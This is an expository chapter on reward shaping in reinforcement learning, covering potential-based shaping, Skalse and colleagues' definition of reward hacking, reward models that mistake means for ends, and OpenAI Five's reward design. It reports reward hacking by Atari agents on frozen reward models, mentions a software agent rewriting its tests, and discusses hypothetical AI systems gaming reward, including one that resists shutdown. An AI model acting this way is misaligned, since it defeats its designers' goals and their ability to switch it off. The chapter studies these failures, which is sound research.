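In any state, the two agents' action values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action. If the agents choose actions by comparing these values, as almost all methods do, they behave identically. Unlike a flat bonus, the potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects.

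Starting values can greatly affect the speed of learning. Wiewiora warns that when an agent must reach a goal, starting values below the true ones can lead to a search whose length grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If actions have predictable results, values that are too high keep the growth polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to another. For a small table of values, setting the starting values is simpler than adding rewards. With a large neural network, setting a separate starting value for each state is difficult, so shaping is still useful.

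### Potential left over at the end

The proof let n grow without limit, but most training episodes end. The agent then keeps γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where it finished. Grześ gives an example with two ways to end an episode:

| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |
| Second goal | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |

The agent starts from a state with zero potential. The second goal is better, but shaping makes the first look better whenever gamma is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

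The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. This includes episodes the designer cuts off at a time limit, since otherwise the agent earns extra reward for being in a promising state when time runs out. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Leaving out the last shaping reward is not enough, because the agent would still be rewarded for the potential of the second-to-last state.

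This rule would have corrected the chess program that earned 0.2 points for each capture. If the potential is 0.2 times the number of pieces captured so far, the program earns the same points during the game but loses them all at the end. Without discounting, a loss with eight captures totals 0 instead of 1.6, and a win with two captures totals 1 instead of 1.4.

The rule also explains why a small bonus for every step can stop an agent from finishing. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step equals the shaping reward from giving every state a potential of −2. This bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends. If the task can end, the last step should raise the potential from −2 to zero, which gives the agent a reward of 2. If the designer leaves out this final reward, finishing is worth 2 points less, the same b / (1 − γ) as before.

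### Discounts that do not match

The γ in the shaping formula must be the discount factor the agent uses for its return. If the agent discounts but the added reward is the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. The added rewards then contribute −Φ(s₀) to the return, plus a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for every step.

Suppose an agent with a gamma of 0.99 is next to a goal worth 1 point, in a state with a potential of 2. With the plain difference, finishing earns 1 − 2 = −1 and waiting earns nothing, so the agent should wait forever. With the correct formula, waiting forever loses 0.02 points per step, or 2 points in total after discounting, so finishing is better by 1 point, as it was without shaping.

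The correct formula can penalize the agent for making progress. If a good move raises its potential from 10 to 10.05, it receives 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. The agent can tell that the move was good only by comparing it with its other options. Jeon and colleagues found that this kind of discounting could make training unstable, so they used the undiscounted difference in potential as the reward and gave up the strict guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged.

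### Potentials that change, and several agents

Designers often want to improve a potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the agent can settle before the potential does, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. The proof requires the added reward to use the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. The reward then adds that number on arrival and subtracts the same number on departure, even if the state's potential changes in between.

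They tested this in a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps. In one version, each state the agent entered received a random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential tended to be higher farther from the goal. The potentials never settled in either version, yet across 100 runs of each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting values, because starting values can't include later changes.

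With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes what they try first.

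In the later paper, Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game in which two agents earn 10 points if they coordinate, lose 10 if they fail to, and earn 5 if the first agent chooses a safe option. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10 percent of the time. Random potentials made them coordinate more often, presumably because they explored more. This was luck, because a different potential could have led them to the safe option instead. Grześ found that a large enough potential at the end of the losing branch creates a new equilibrium in which both agents go there, so the rule about endings matters here too.

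### Advice that does not fit a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. In the 20-by-20 grid, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues took the advice to move right or down and turned it into a potential that the agent learned during training. They believed this method preserved the optimal policy whatever the advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, one of the method's inventors, found a flaw in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the amount left over after cancellation also depends on the action. Once the potential has settled, its change at each step equals, on average, the bonus the advice would have given directly.

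Earlier tests had used only helpful advice, so the flaw had not shown. The researchers built a grid of four squares and rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. It never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. They could restore the guarantee by adding the current potential back whenever the agent compared actions. But the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice, even when the advice was good.

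Their alternative does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of values for the task and another for the advice, and at first it uses both to choose actions. The weight on the advice then falls to zero. Good advice sped up learning in the larger grid and in pole balancing, and the agent still found the best route in the small grid when the advice was bad. However, the researchers removed bad advice faster, which a designer could do only after finding out that it was bad.

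### What shaping does for a running robot

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. A potential can therefore greatly change what an agent learns, for better or worse. Jeon and colleagues examined this by using PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run. The basic rewards were mostly for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for falling and wasteful movements. The researchers then added three rewards, for keeping the body upright, staying near a height of 0.60 metres, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. They gave these either directly at every step or as changes in a potential, and trained each version ten times.

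| Measure | Basic rewards only | Direct rewards added | Potential-based rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between runs at the end | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average height while running | Not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Potential-based rewards only slightly sped up learning and raised the final score on the basic rewards. Their larger benefit was reliability, since results changed much less when the researchers varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth to ten times its original value. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

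The designers had picked a running height of 0.60 metres by hand. The direct reward kept the robot almost exactly at that height, while the potential-based reward let it run about 4 centimetres higher. Both kinds of reward were useful, because without any added rewards the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns.

The researchers rewarded the agent for the undiscounted change in potential at each step, but the agent used a gamma of 0.99. The potential-based version therefore still contained a direct reward of about 1 percent of the potential per step, which may be why giving up the strict guarantee did so little harm here.

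### Potentials from vision and language models

A potential can be wrong without changing the best policy, so it can be built from judgments that are easy to get but unreliable. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, showed a small vision-language model pairs of images from a robot task and asked which was closer to the goal. They trained a network on the answers and used its scores as the potential. They set the potential to zero at the end of each episode and kept it below 0.9 before then, so that reaching a goal worth 1 point would still bring a positive reward.

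The labels were poor, with between 48 and 75 percent correct across seven tasks. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. One of the two models chose the second image in at least 80 percent of comparisons, whatever order the images were in. Even so, shaping sped up learning on all seven tasks compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two with the worst labels. Each result is an average of only five runs.

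The researchers also added the scores from such a network directly to the task reward. This helped about as much as shaping in two of the five tasks in their main comparison, but hindered learning in the other three. In one of those three, turning on a stove burner, 70 percent of the labels were correct, so fairly accurate judgments were not enough to make adding the scores directly safe.

In a separate test, they replaced the model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. When at least 60 percent of the labels were right, the agent learned faster than it did without shaping. When every label was wrong, it did worse at first but still learned the task, as the theorem suggests.

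Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, offer another possible potential. Their model predicts, after each token, how much of a language model's response is still to come. It expresses this as a value between −1 and 0:

V = −(1 − γᴸ)

where L is the number of tokens left. With a gamma of 0.999, for example, the value is about −0.63 with 1,000 tokens left and −0.10 with 100 left. The researchers suggest using these values for shaping but have not yet trained a language model that way. As a potential alone, they could not make shorter answers optimal, because shaping doesn't change what is optimal. For that, the designers would have to include a cost for length in the reward itself.

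### When a proxy can't be hacked at all

Potential-based shaping is safe because it ranks all policies in the same order as the original reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy reward could be safe without preserving that order. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average return under one and lowers it under the other. If no such change exists, raising the average return under the proxy never lowers it under the true reward.

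One example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms. The kitchen still earns nothing, but a set with a lower true score never gets a higher proxy score.

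This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 against 1.9), so training on the proxy would favour the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any task with a finite number of states and actions, two reward functions can be unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.

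This is because a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction of change in these frequencies that increases returns fastest. Someone who wants to go north and someone who wants to go north-east will agree about most steps, but a step to the west-north-west helps the first and sets back the second. A policy that can change its probabilities slightly can take such a step in any available direction. Disagreement is impossible only if the two rewards have the same direction, or if one has no direction because it gives every policy the same return.

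Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because small changes among them are still possible. Considering only policies that are almost free of randomness does not help either. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, there are always unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward, as the one that ignored the kitchen did.

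Potential-based shaping fits the theorem because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An intermediate reward that changes the ranking at all is hackable, unless it makes the total reward constant. This definition is strict because it counts even tiny changes, and changes among policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

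A shaped reward that agrees perfectly with the original is useful only if the original is right. The software agent that can rewrite its tests gains exactly as much by doing so with potential-based shaping as without it.

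## Learned rewards that mistake means for ends

For many tasks, nobody can write a reward that captures what they want. Designers can instead train a reward model, a network that infers the reward from people's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised a way to do this for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers fitted the reward model so that the preferred clips tended to have the higher total reward.

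This fit assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within the two clips. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider that implausible. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will often prefer a clip in which the program captures the opponent's queen. Neither clip contains a win, so the capture appeals only because it makes a later win more likely. The reward model can represent that better chance only as reward, so it assigns a reward to the capture itself. The agent then has the same reason to chase pieces as the chess program that earned 0.2 points per capture, although here no designer chose the bonus.

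### Mixing reward with value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value, and define how much of it a proxy reward contains. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state under the best policy. A proxy r̂ has a degree of conflation β if

r̂ = (1 − β) r + βV*

apart from rescaling or adding a constant, neither of which changes how the proxy ranks policies in their setting. With a β of 0 the proxy would be the true reward. With a β of 1 it pays for a state's value as if it were reward.

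Even a little conflation of means with ends can be harmful, although it only rewards the agent for being in states that people consider promising. The researchers show this with a three-state example: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward M. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to leave, though an attempt rarely succeeds. Leaving takes it to the means, where it can stay or move on to the end. From the end it always returns to the common state. The researchers judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting.

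Suppose M is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 percent of the time. The intended cycle then takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end. The cycle earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent trained on this proxy should therefore stop at the means, even though the end is one step away. Moving on would lead to about 100 steps in the common state. Any reward above 0.99 points for the means has this effect.

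Even a slight conflation of means and end is enough to produce such a reward, because the means is almost as valuable as the end. If the common state has a value of 0, the means has a value of 97.06 and the end 99.03.

| β | Average proxy reward for the cycle | Average proxy reward for staying at the means | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
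| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 1.02 | 3.90 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

The best policy under the proxy changes at a β of about 0.02. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded half the time, the agent could return to the end every four steps on average, and β would have to exceed about 0.58 for the best policy to change.

### How fitting a reward can produce its value

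Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. However small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Their second theorem shows how conflation can arise. It assumes that people score a clip by the reward within it plus the value of its final state, and that they usually choose the higher-scoring one. It also assumes that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states directly or indirectly. With unlimited data, the standard fit then returns V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

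For example, one clip might show the agent staying in the common state and the other might show it reaching the means. Both clips start in the same place, so people compare only the values of the clips' final states, 0 and 97.06. The standard fit treats the difference in value as a difference in reward, so it gives the means 97.06 points more than the common state, although the true reward for the means is 1 point lower.

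The third theorem shows that an agent maximising a reward learned this way in the three-state example will stay at the means. If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 percent, M only has to be greater than about 1.01 for this to happen. The error comes from the fit's assumption about what people are judging. Better-informed judges would not help, because the people in this theorem already know the correct value of every state.

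According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often visit the states with high rewards but can often visit some states that have a high value and a reward well below average. The first condition is common because many tasks end when the agent succeeds.

The theorems about bad policies cover only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a more general result to future work. They think their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. They expect the standard fit to return some blend of r and V* when the clips are longer, but do not calculate its degree of conflation.

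### A ladder and a window

The best-known cases in trained agents come from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. The reward model normally kept learning alongside the agent, but the researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their learned reward rose while their game score fell.

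Marklund and colleagues describe videos of two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent earned a high learned reward for climbing the ladder, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and collected learned reward without catching him. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the learned reward was also high for nearly catching him. Marklund and colleagues attribute this part of the failure to a problem other than conflation.

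In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program chose between the clips according to the game score. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, but only one run per game had human judges, so these models probably learned from the program's choices. Human foresight is therefore an unlikely cause of the ladder case, although *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, presents the case as the result of fitting a reward to human choices.

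Ibarz and colleagues point instead to imprecise timing in the learned reward, which matched the score only roughly over short intervals. A clip in which the agent takes a key may also show it approaching the key, and a model fitted to the clip's total can easily assign some of the reward to the approach. In some runs, the researchers also added comparisons that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the agent's, which could have led the model to reward steps along the expert's route. Whatever the cause, the agent on the ladder had found an intermediate step that was rewarded and could repeat it for more reward.

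The runs with human judges are better evidence that people reward behaviour that looks promising. The researchers told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, human judgments worked better than the program's, probably because they happened to shape the reward helpfully.

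Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When the reward model kept learning, the judges could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's behaviour. This works as long as the judges can recognise the exploit from a short clip.

Marklund and colleagues also give two hypothetical examples. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for longer and longer periods. A reward model fitted to choices between therapists' transcripts might reward each short period of resistance. A cured patient would stop coming, so the AI therapist could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever. In the other example, people want an AI system to shut down, but the learned reward model rewards steps towards shutdown, so the system could get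 more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. This differs from the usual argument that a system resists shutdown because it can't pursue its other goals once it is off.

### Why subtracting the state's value matters

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Fitting a reward to such preferences in the standard way then yields each action's advantage under the best policy, Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

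The exact advantage is safe to use as a reward because doing so is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. The best action in every state earns 0, and worse actions earn negative rewards.

In the three-state example, using V* as the reward would give the agent 97.06 points for every step it stayed at the means. The advantage subtracts the value the agent already had, so the agent gets no credit for staying in a valuable state. It loses 1.97 points per step instead, which is the actual 1-point penalty at the means plus the 0.97 points the agent would have averaged by following the cycle. Moving on to the end has an advantage of 0, so the agent should move on.

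An estimate of the advantage can lose this protection. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. If the estimates are all 1.5 points too high, they still predict the same choices between clips of equal length, so the data can't reveal the error. But when the estimates are used as rewards, a step away earns −0.5 and the step back earns 1.5. The agent gains a point every time it goes back and forth, so it never finishes.

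Knox and colleagues tested such estimates in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated judges that chose by advantage. They compared agents that used the estimates as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest estimate in each state. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the difference was in the direction predicted by whether any loop had a positive total reward. A loop with a positive total keeps an agent from finishing, while an agent that loses reward on every loop will try to end the episode even when it should continue.

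Marklund and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that agents do poorly with approximate advantages. The paper itself concludes more mildly that confusing the advantage with reward is "not particularly harmful" if designers deal with the problem of loops. One remedy is to subtract each state's highest estimate from all of that state's estimates, so that the best action scores 0 again. With this correction, the two kinds of agent performed equally well in all 90 grid worlds.

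Knox and colleagues do not recommend the correction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people actually judge clips by the rewards within them. They prefer to include clips that continue after a task has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. Including these clips moved the highest estimates closer to 0, but not all the way.

### Learning the reward and the value separately

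Even an exact advantage can be a bad reward if people are wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid. This person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer clips in which it heads left. Using the advantages this person perceives as the reward would encourage the robot to walk into the wall.

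Their remedy is to fit two functions to the same choices, one for reward and one for value:

score of a clip = total reward within the clip + V(final state)

The mistaken belief then goes into V, and the agent trains only on the reward. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, two simulated people had the same goal, but one believed that the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both.

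When no pair of clips ended in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, since Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 for an entire Atari game. Learning is faster if both clips in a pair end in the same state, because the values cancel, but such pairs may be hard to find in a complex task.

Another solution is to keep the agent from adding up the scores. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained them to maximise the score of each response separately, even in conversations with many turns. This is equivalent to a discount factor (gamma) of 0, so a model gains nothing by giving a worse response now to collect more scores for promise later. It then makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage, because the same response scores highest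 either way.

A score that predicts success can also be useful without serving as a reward. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a language model estimates, partway through a coding task, how likely an agent's work is to pass the final tests. The method uses these estimates to rank partial attempts at the same task, so overestimating every attempt by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

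## OpenAI Five: a long game learned from shaped rewards

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It learned with the help of a critic that predicted its future reward, and its designers added twenty intermediate rewards and penalties to the reward for winning.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base. Every player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. Along the way, heroes collect gold and experience, which make them stronger, and attack the towers that guard three paths, or lanes, between the bases. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, so a typical 45-minute game took about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

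Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The network learned with PPO, playing 80 percent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In August 2018 it lost both its games against professionals at The International, the game's annual championship, but the following April it beat the champions, Team OG, two games to none. It also won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although in 3,140 of those wins the human players gave up. The system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and some of its decisions, such as which items to buy, followed hand-written rules.

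### The reward table

These are some of the rewards that Berner and colleagues list:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
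| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Last hit | −0.16 | The hero who made the hit |

The last two rows of the table deduct points for useful actions, but each deduction cancels only part of the reward the hero has already received for that action. Killing an enemy brings gold and experience, which both earn points. If a kill brought 200 gold and 200 experience, for example, the hero would earn 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1 point. A last hit, the blow that kills one of the many small computer-controlled units on the map, earned about 0.56 points through gold and experience, and the deduction reduced this to about 0.4.

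Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but state that its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't explain why, but the table suggests several reasons. Some of the rewards behave like changes in a potential. A hero loses points when its health falls and regains them when it heals, so repeatedly being hurt and healing earns nothing overall. But a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold. The designers also rewarded plain differences in health, without the discount factor that the theorem requires, and they did not take back the accumulated rewards at the end of the game, so a team could lose and still keep what it had earned for gold and towers.

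The researchers wrote the table at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of the game, and report only minor tweaks afterwards. They made at least one change overnight, after OpenAI Five lost its first game at The International, and the system lost again the next day. Filip Wolski, one of the researchers, told The Register (2018) that winning still earned the largest reward but that they had decided to lower an intermediate one.

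### Three adjustments to the rewards

The designers then adjusted these rewards in three ways. The first was to subtract the enemy's average reward from each hero's own:

adjusted reward = hero's reward − average reward of the five enemy heroes

The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero. OpenAI's *OpenAI Five* (2018) explains that this was meant to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain. Suppose the two teams left each other alone and every hero collected 1,000 gold. Without the subtraction, each hero would earn 6 points, and because the same network controlled both sides, it might well have learned to maintain the truce. With the subtraction, each hero would earn 6 − 6 = 0.

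The second adjustment reduced every reward except the one for winning as the game went on:

reward at time T = original reward × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so they collect far more gold and experience near the end. Berner and colleagues write that without the decay, training concentrated on the late game and neglected the beginning. The decay also made winning relatively more important as a game went on. At the start, collecting 833 gold gave a hero as much reward as winning. After 45 minutes, it took about 8,300 gold to match a win.

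As a useful side effect, the decay limits how much reward a leading team can gain by delaying its win. If a team collects gold faster than its enemy by a constant amount, then however long it stalls after minute 45, its extra reward can't exceed what two minutes of the same lead would have earned at the start of the game. The limit is looser in practice, because the lead can grow as the heroes get stronger.

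The third adjustment, which the designers called team spirit, set how far heroes shared their rewards:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team's average is 0.2. When τ is 0, the hero keeps the whole point. When τ is 0.3, it gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. When τ is 1, all five get 0.2.

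The designers wanted heroes to act for the team, which calls for a τ of 1. Full sharing also removes the incentive that led the midfielder to pass back and forth for credit at a teammate's expense. But it makes credit noisier, because every hero's reward depends on what the other four do. The designers therefore started with a low τ, so that each hero could learn the basics of fighting from its own rewards, and raised it to 1 during training. In small experiments, a τ of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. The designers expected 1 to be best later in training, but these experiments did not run long enough to test that.

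### How credit crossed a 45-minute game

Berner and colleagues express the discount horizon in seconds of game time:

horizon = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

where 0.133 seconds is the time between decisions. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the course of training. This greatly changed how much weight the agent gave to distant rewards:

| Horizon | Gamma | Weight of a reward 10 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
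|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | Less than 0.01% | Almost none |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 3.6% | Almost none |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 19% | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 49% | 4% |

Even with the longest horizon, a win 45 minutes away added only about 0.2 points to the return at the start of a game. The heroes could earn the same by collecting 33 gold each. The agent must therefore have learned how to play the opening minutes mostly from intermediate rewards.

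The system calculated advantages using generalised advantage estimation with a lambda of 0.95, so an action's direct credit for later events faded over about 20 decisions, or less than 3 seconds. The machines that played the games sent their data in pieces covering 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the result, and the network learned from 16 decisions at a time. A decision in the opening minutes was never in the same piece of data as the end of the game, so the system used the critic's estimate at the end of each piece to account for the rest of the game.

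OpenAI Five thus linked an early decision to a tower that fell ten minutes later through a long chain of value estimates, each learned from the next, as in the maze. Learning this way takes a great deal of experience, and OpenAI estimates that the system had played for about 45,000 years by April 2019. The researchers had expected such a long game to require new algorithms, perhaps ones that planned in larger units than single actions, but found that running PPO at a very large scale was enough.

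To test whether training could assign credit over such long periods, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the version they had started from. This held up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller. The researchers conclude that training could assign credit accurately over those periods.

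The result supports that conclusion, but a longer horizon also changes what the agent maximises, giving more weight to winning and to buildings that fall later. Agents may therefore have won more partly because their goal was closer to the designers'. The longest horizon was also unnecessary. In Rerun, a second training run that used the final version of the game and network from the start, the researchers raised the horizon only to 360 seconds. Rerun still won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

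In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans inside the network by training small additional networks to read its memory and predict events such as the destruction of a tower. They tested these on 1,000 games and found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead, much further than the 2.1 seconds covered by each 16-decision sample. In one game against OG, the additional networks predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In another game against OG, they stopped predicting an attack when an enemy hero arrived to defend. Some of this could be ordinary forecasting, since a tower under pressure is likely to fall whether or not a hero has a plan. But the networks predicted which hero would take part, which is harder to guess from the state of the tower alone.

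### Predicting the winner

In June 2018, the researchers also gave OpenAI Five an output that predicted its chance of winning, so they could see how the network assessed a game. They trained it in much the same way as the critic. In the last piece of a game, the target was the result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every earlier piece, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of that piece. Unlike the critic's estimate, the prediction was not discounted, and gold and towers affected it only as signs of who would win. The prediction earned the agent no reward and only slightly influenced the rest of the network.

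OpenAI's *OpenAI Five Benchmark* (2018) describes three games against a team of strong players, most of whom had played professionally. Before the first game, the network estimated that it had a 95 percent chance of winning, although human observers thought the teams were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. It estimated a 76.2 percent chance before the second game and won that too. In the third, the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for the network, which predicted a 2.9 percent chance of winning and lost, although its estimate rose to 17 percent at one point. Three games are too few to show whether the percentages were accurate, but the predictions were good enough to help choose heroes. The researchers had the network estimate its chances for each of 11 million possible match-ups, and a search program used these estimates to make its picks.

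### Training on wins alone

To see whether the agent needed intermediate rewards, Berner and colleagues trained a smaller version only on wins and losses. They gave it a horizon of one hour because a shorter horizon would have given the final result almost no weight for most of the game. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. On their scale, an agent acting at random scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of games.

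The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-scripted program that could beat beginners, so it beat that program consistently. This surprised the researchers. But the agent needed much more experience than one with intermediate rewards, and its rating stayed far below the 254 reached by the version that beat OG. After watching its games, the researchers thought it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. Its weaker early play would make sense if early actions were the hardest to credit.

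OpenAI had seen something similar in an earlier one-on-one version of the game. With a reward only for winning or losing, training took about ten times as long and stalled for a while in the middle. The agent reached the level of semi-professional players but not that of OpenAI's best program.

Self-play probably explains how such an agent learned anything. When an agent plays against an equally bad copy of itself, one of them still wins, so every finished game contains a success to learn from. An agent tossing a coin in a ten-fork maze, by contrast, hardly ever finds the exit. The experiment does not show whether wins alone could have produced a champion, because it was small and the researchers stopped it long before it had used as much computing as the main run.

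### Where reward and winning parted

At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came their way. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. The agents had not discovered that splitting up would earn more reward overall. This was not reward hacking, because staying together was a poor policy even by the reward table's own measure.

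The designers responded with another intermediate reward. In each training game, they assigned every hero at random to one or more lanes and deducted 0.15 points for each second it spent elsewhere. A hero lost 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, nearly twice the reward for a win. They later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found little difference, so the penalty may not have been necessary. Grouping was also not always a mistake, since OpenAI's June 2018 post lists an attack by all five heroes among the advanced strategies the system had learned.

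A second case shows more directly that play could improve without raising the shaped reward. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting 128 of its roughly 159 million parameters to zero made the agent stronger. The altered version won about 55 percent of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not produced the improvement. The 128 parameters were left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit, and nobody knows why setting them to zero helped. Changing them in other random directions always made the agent worse.

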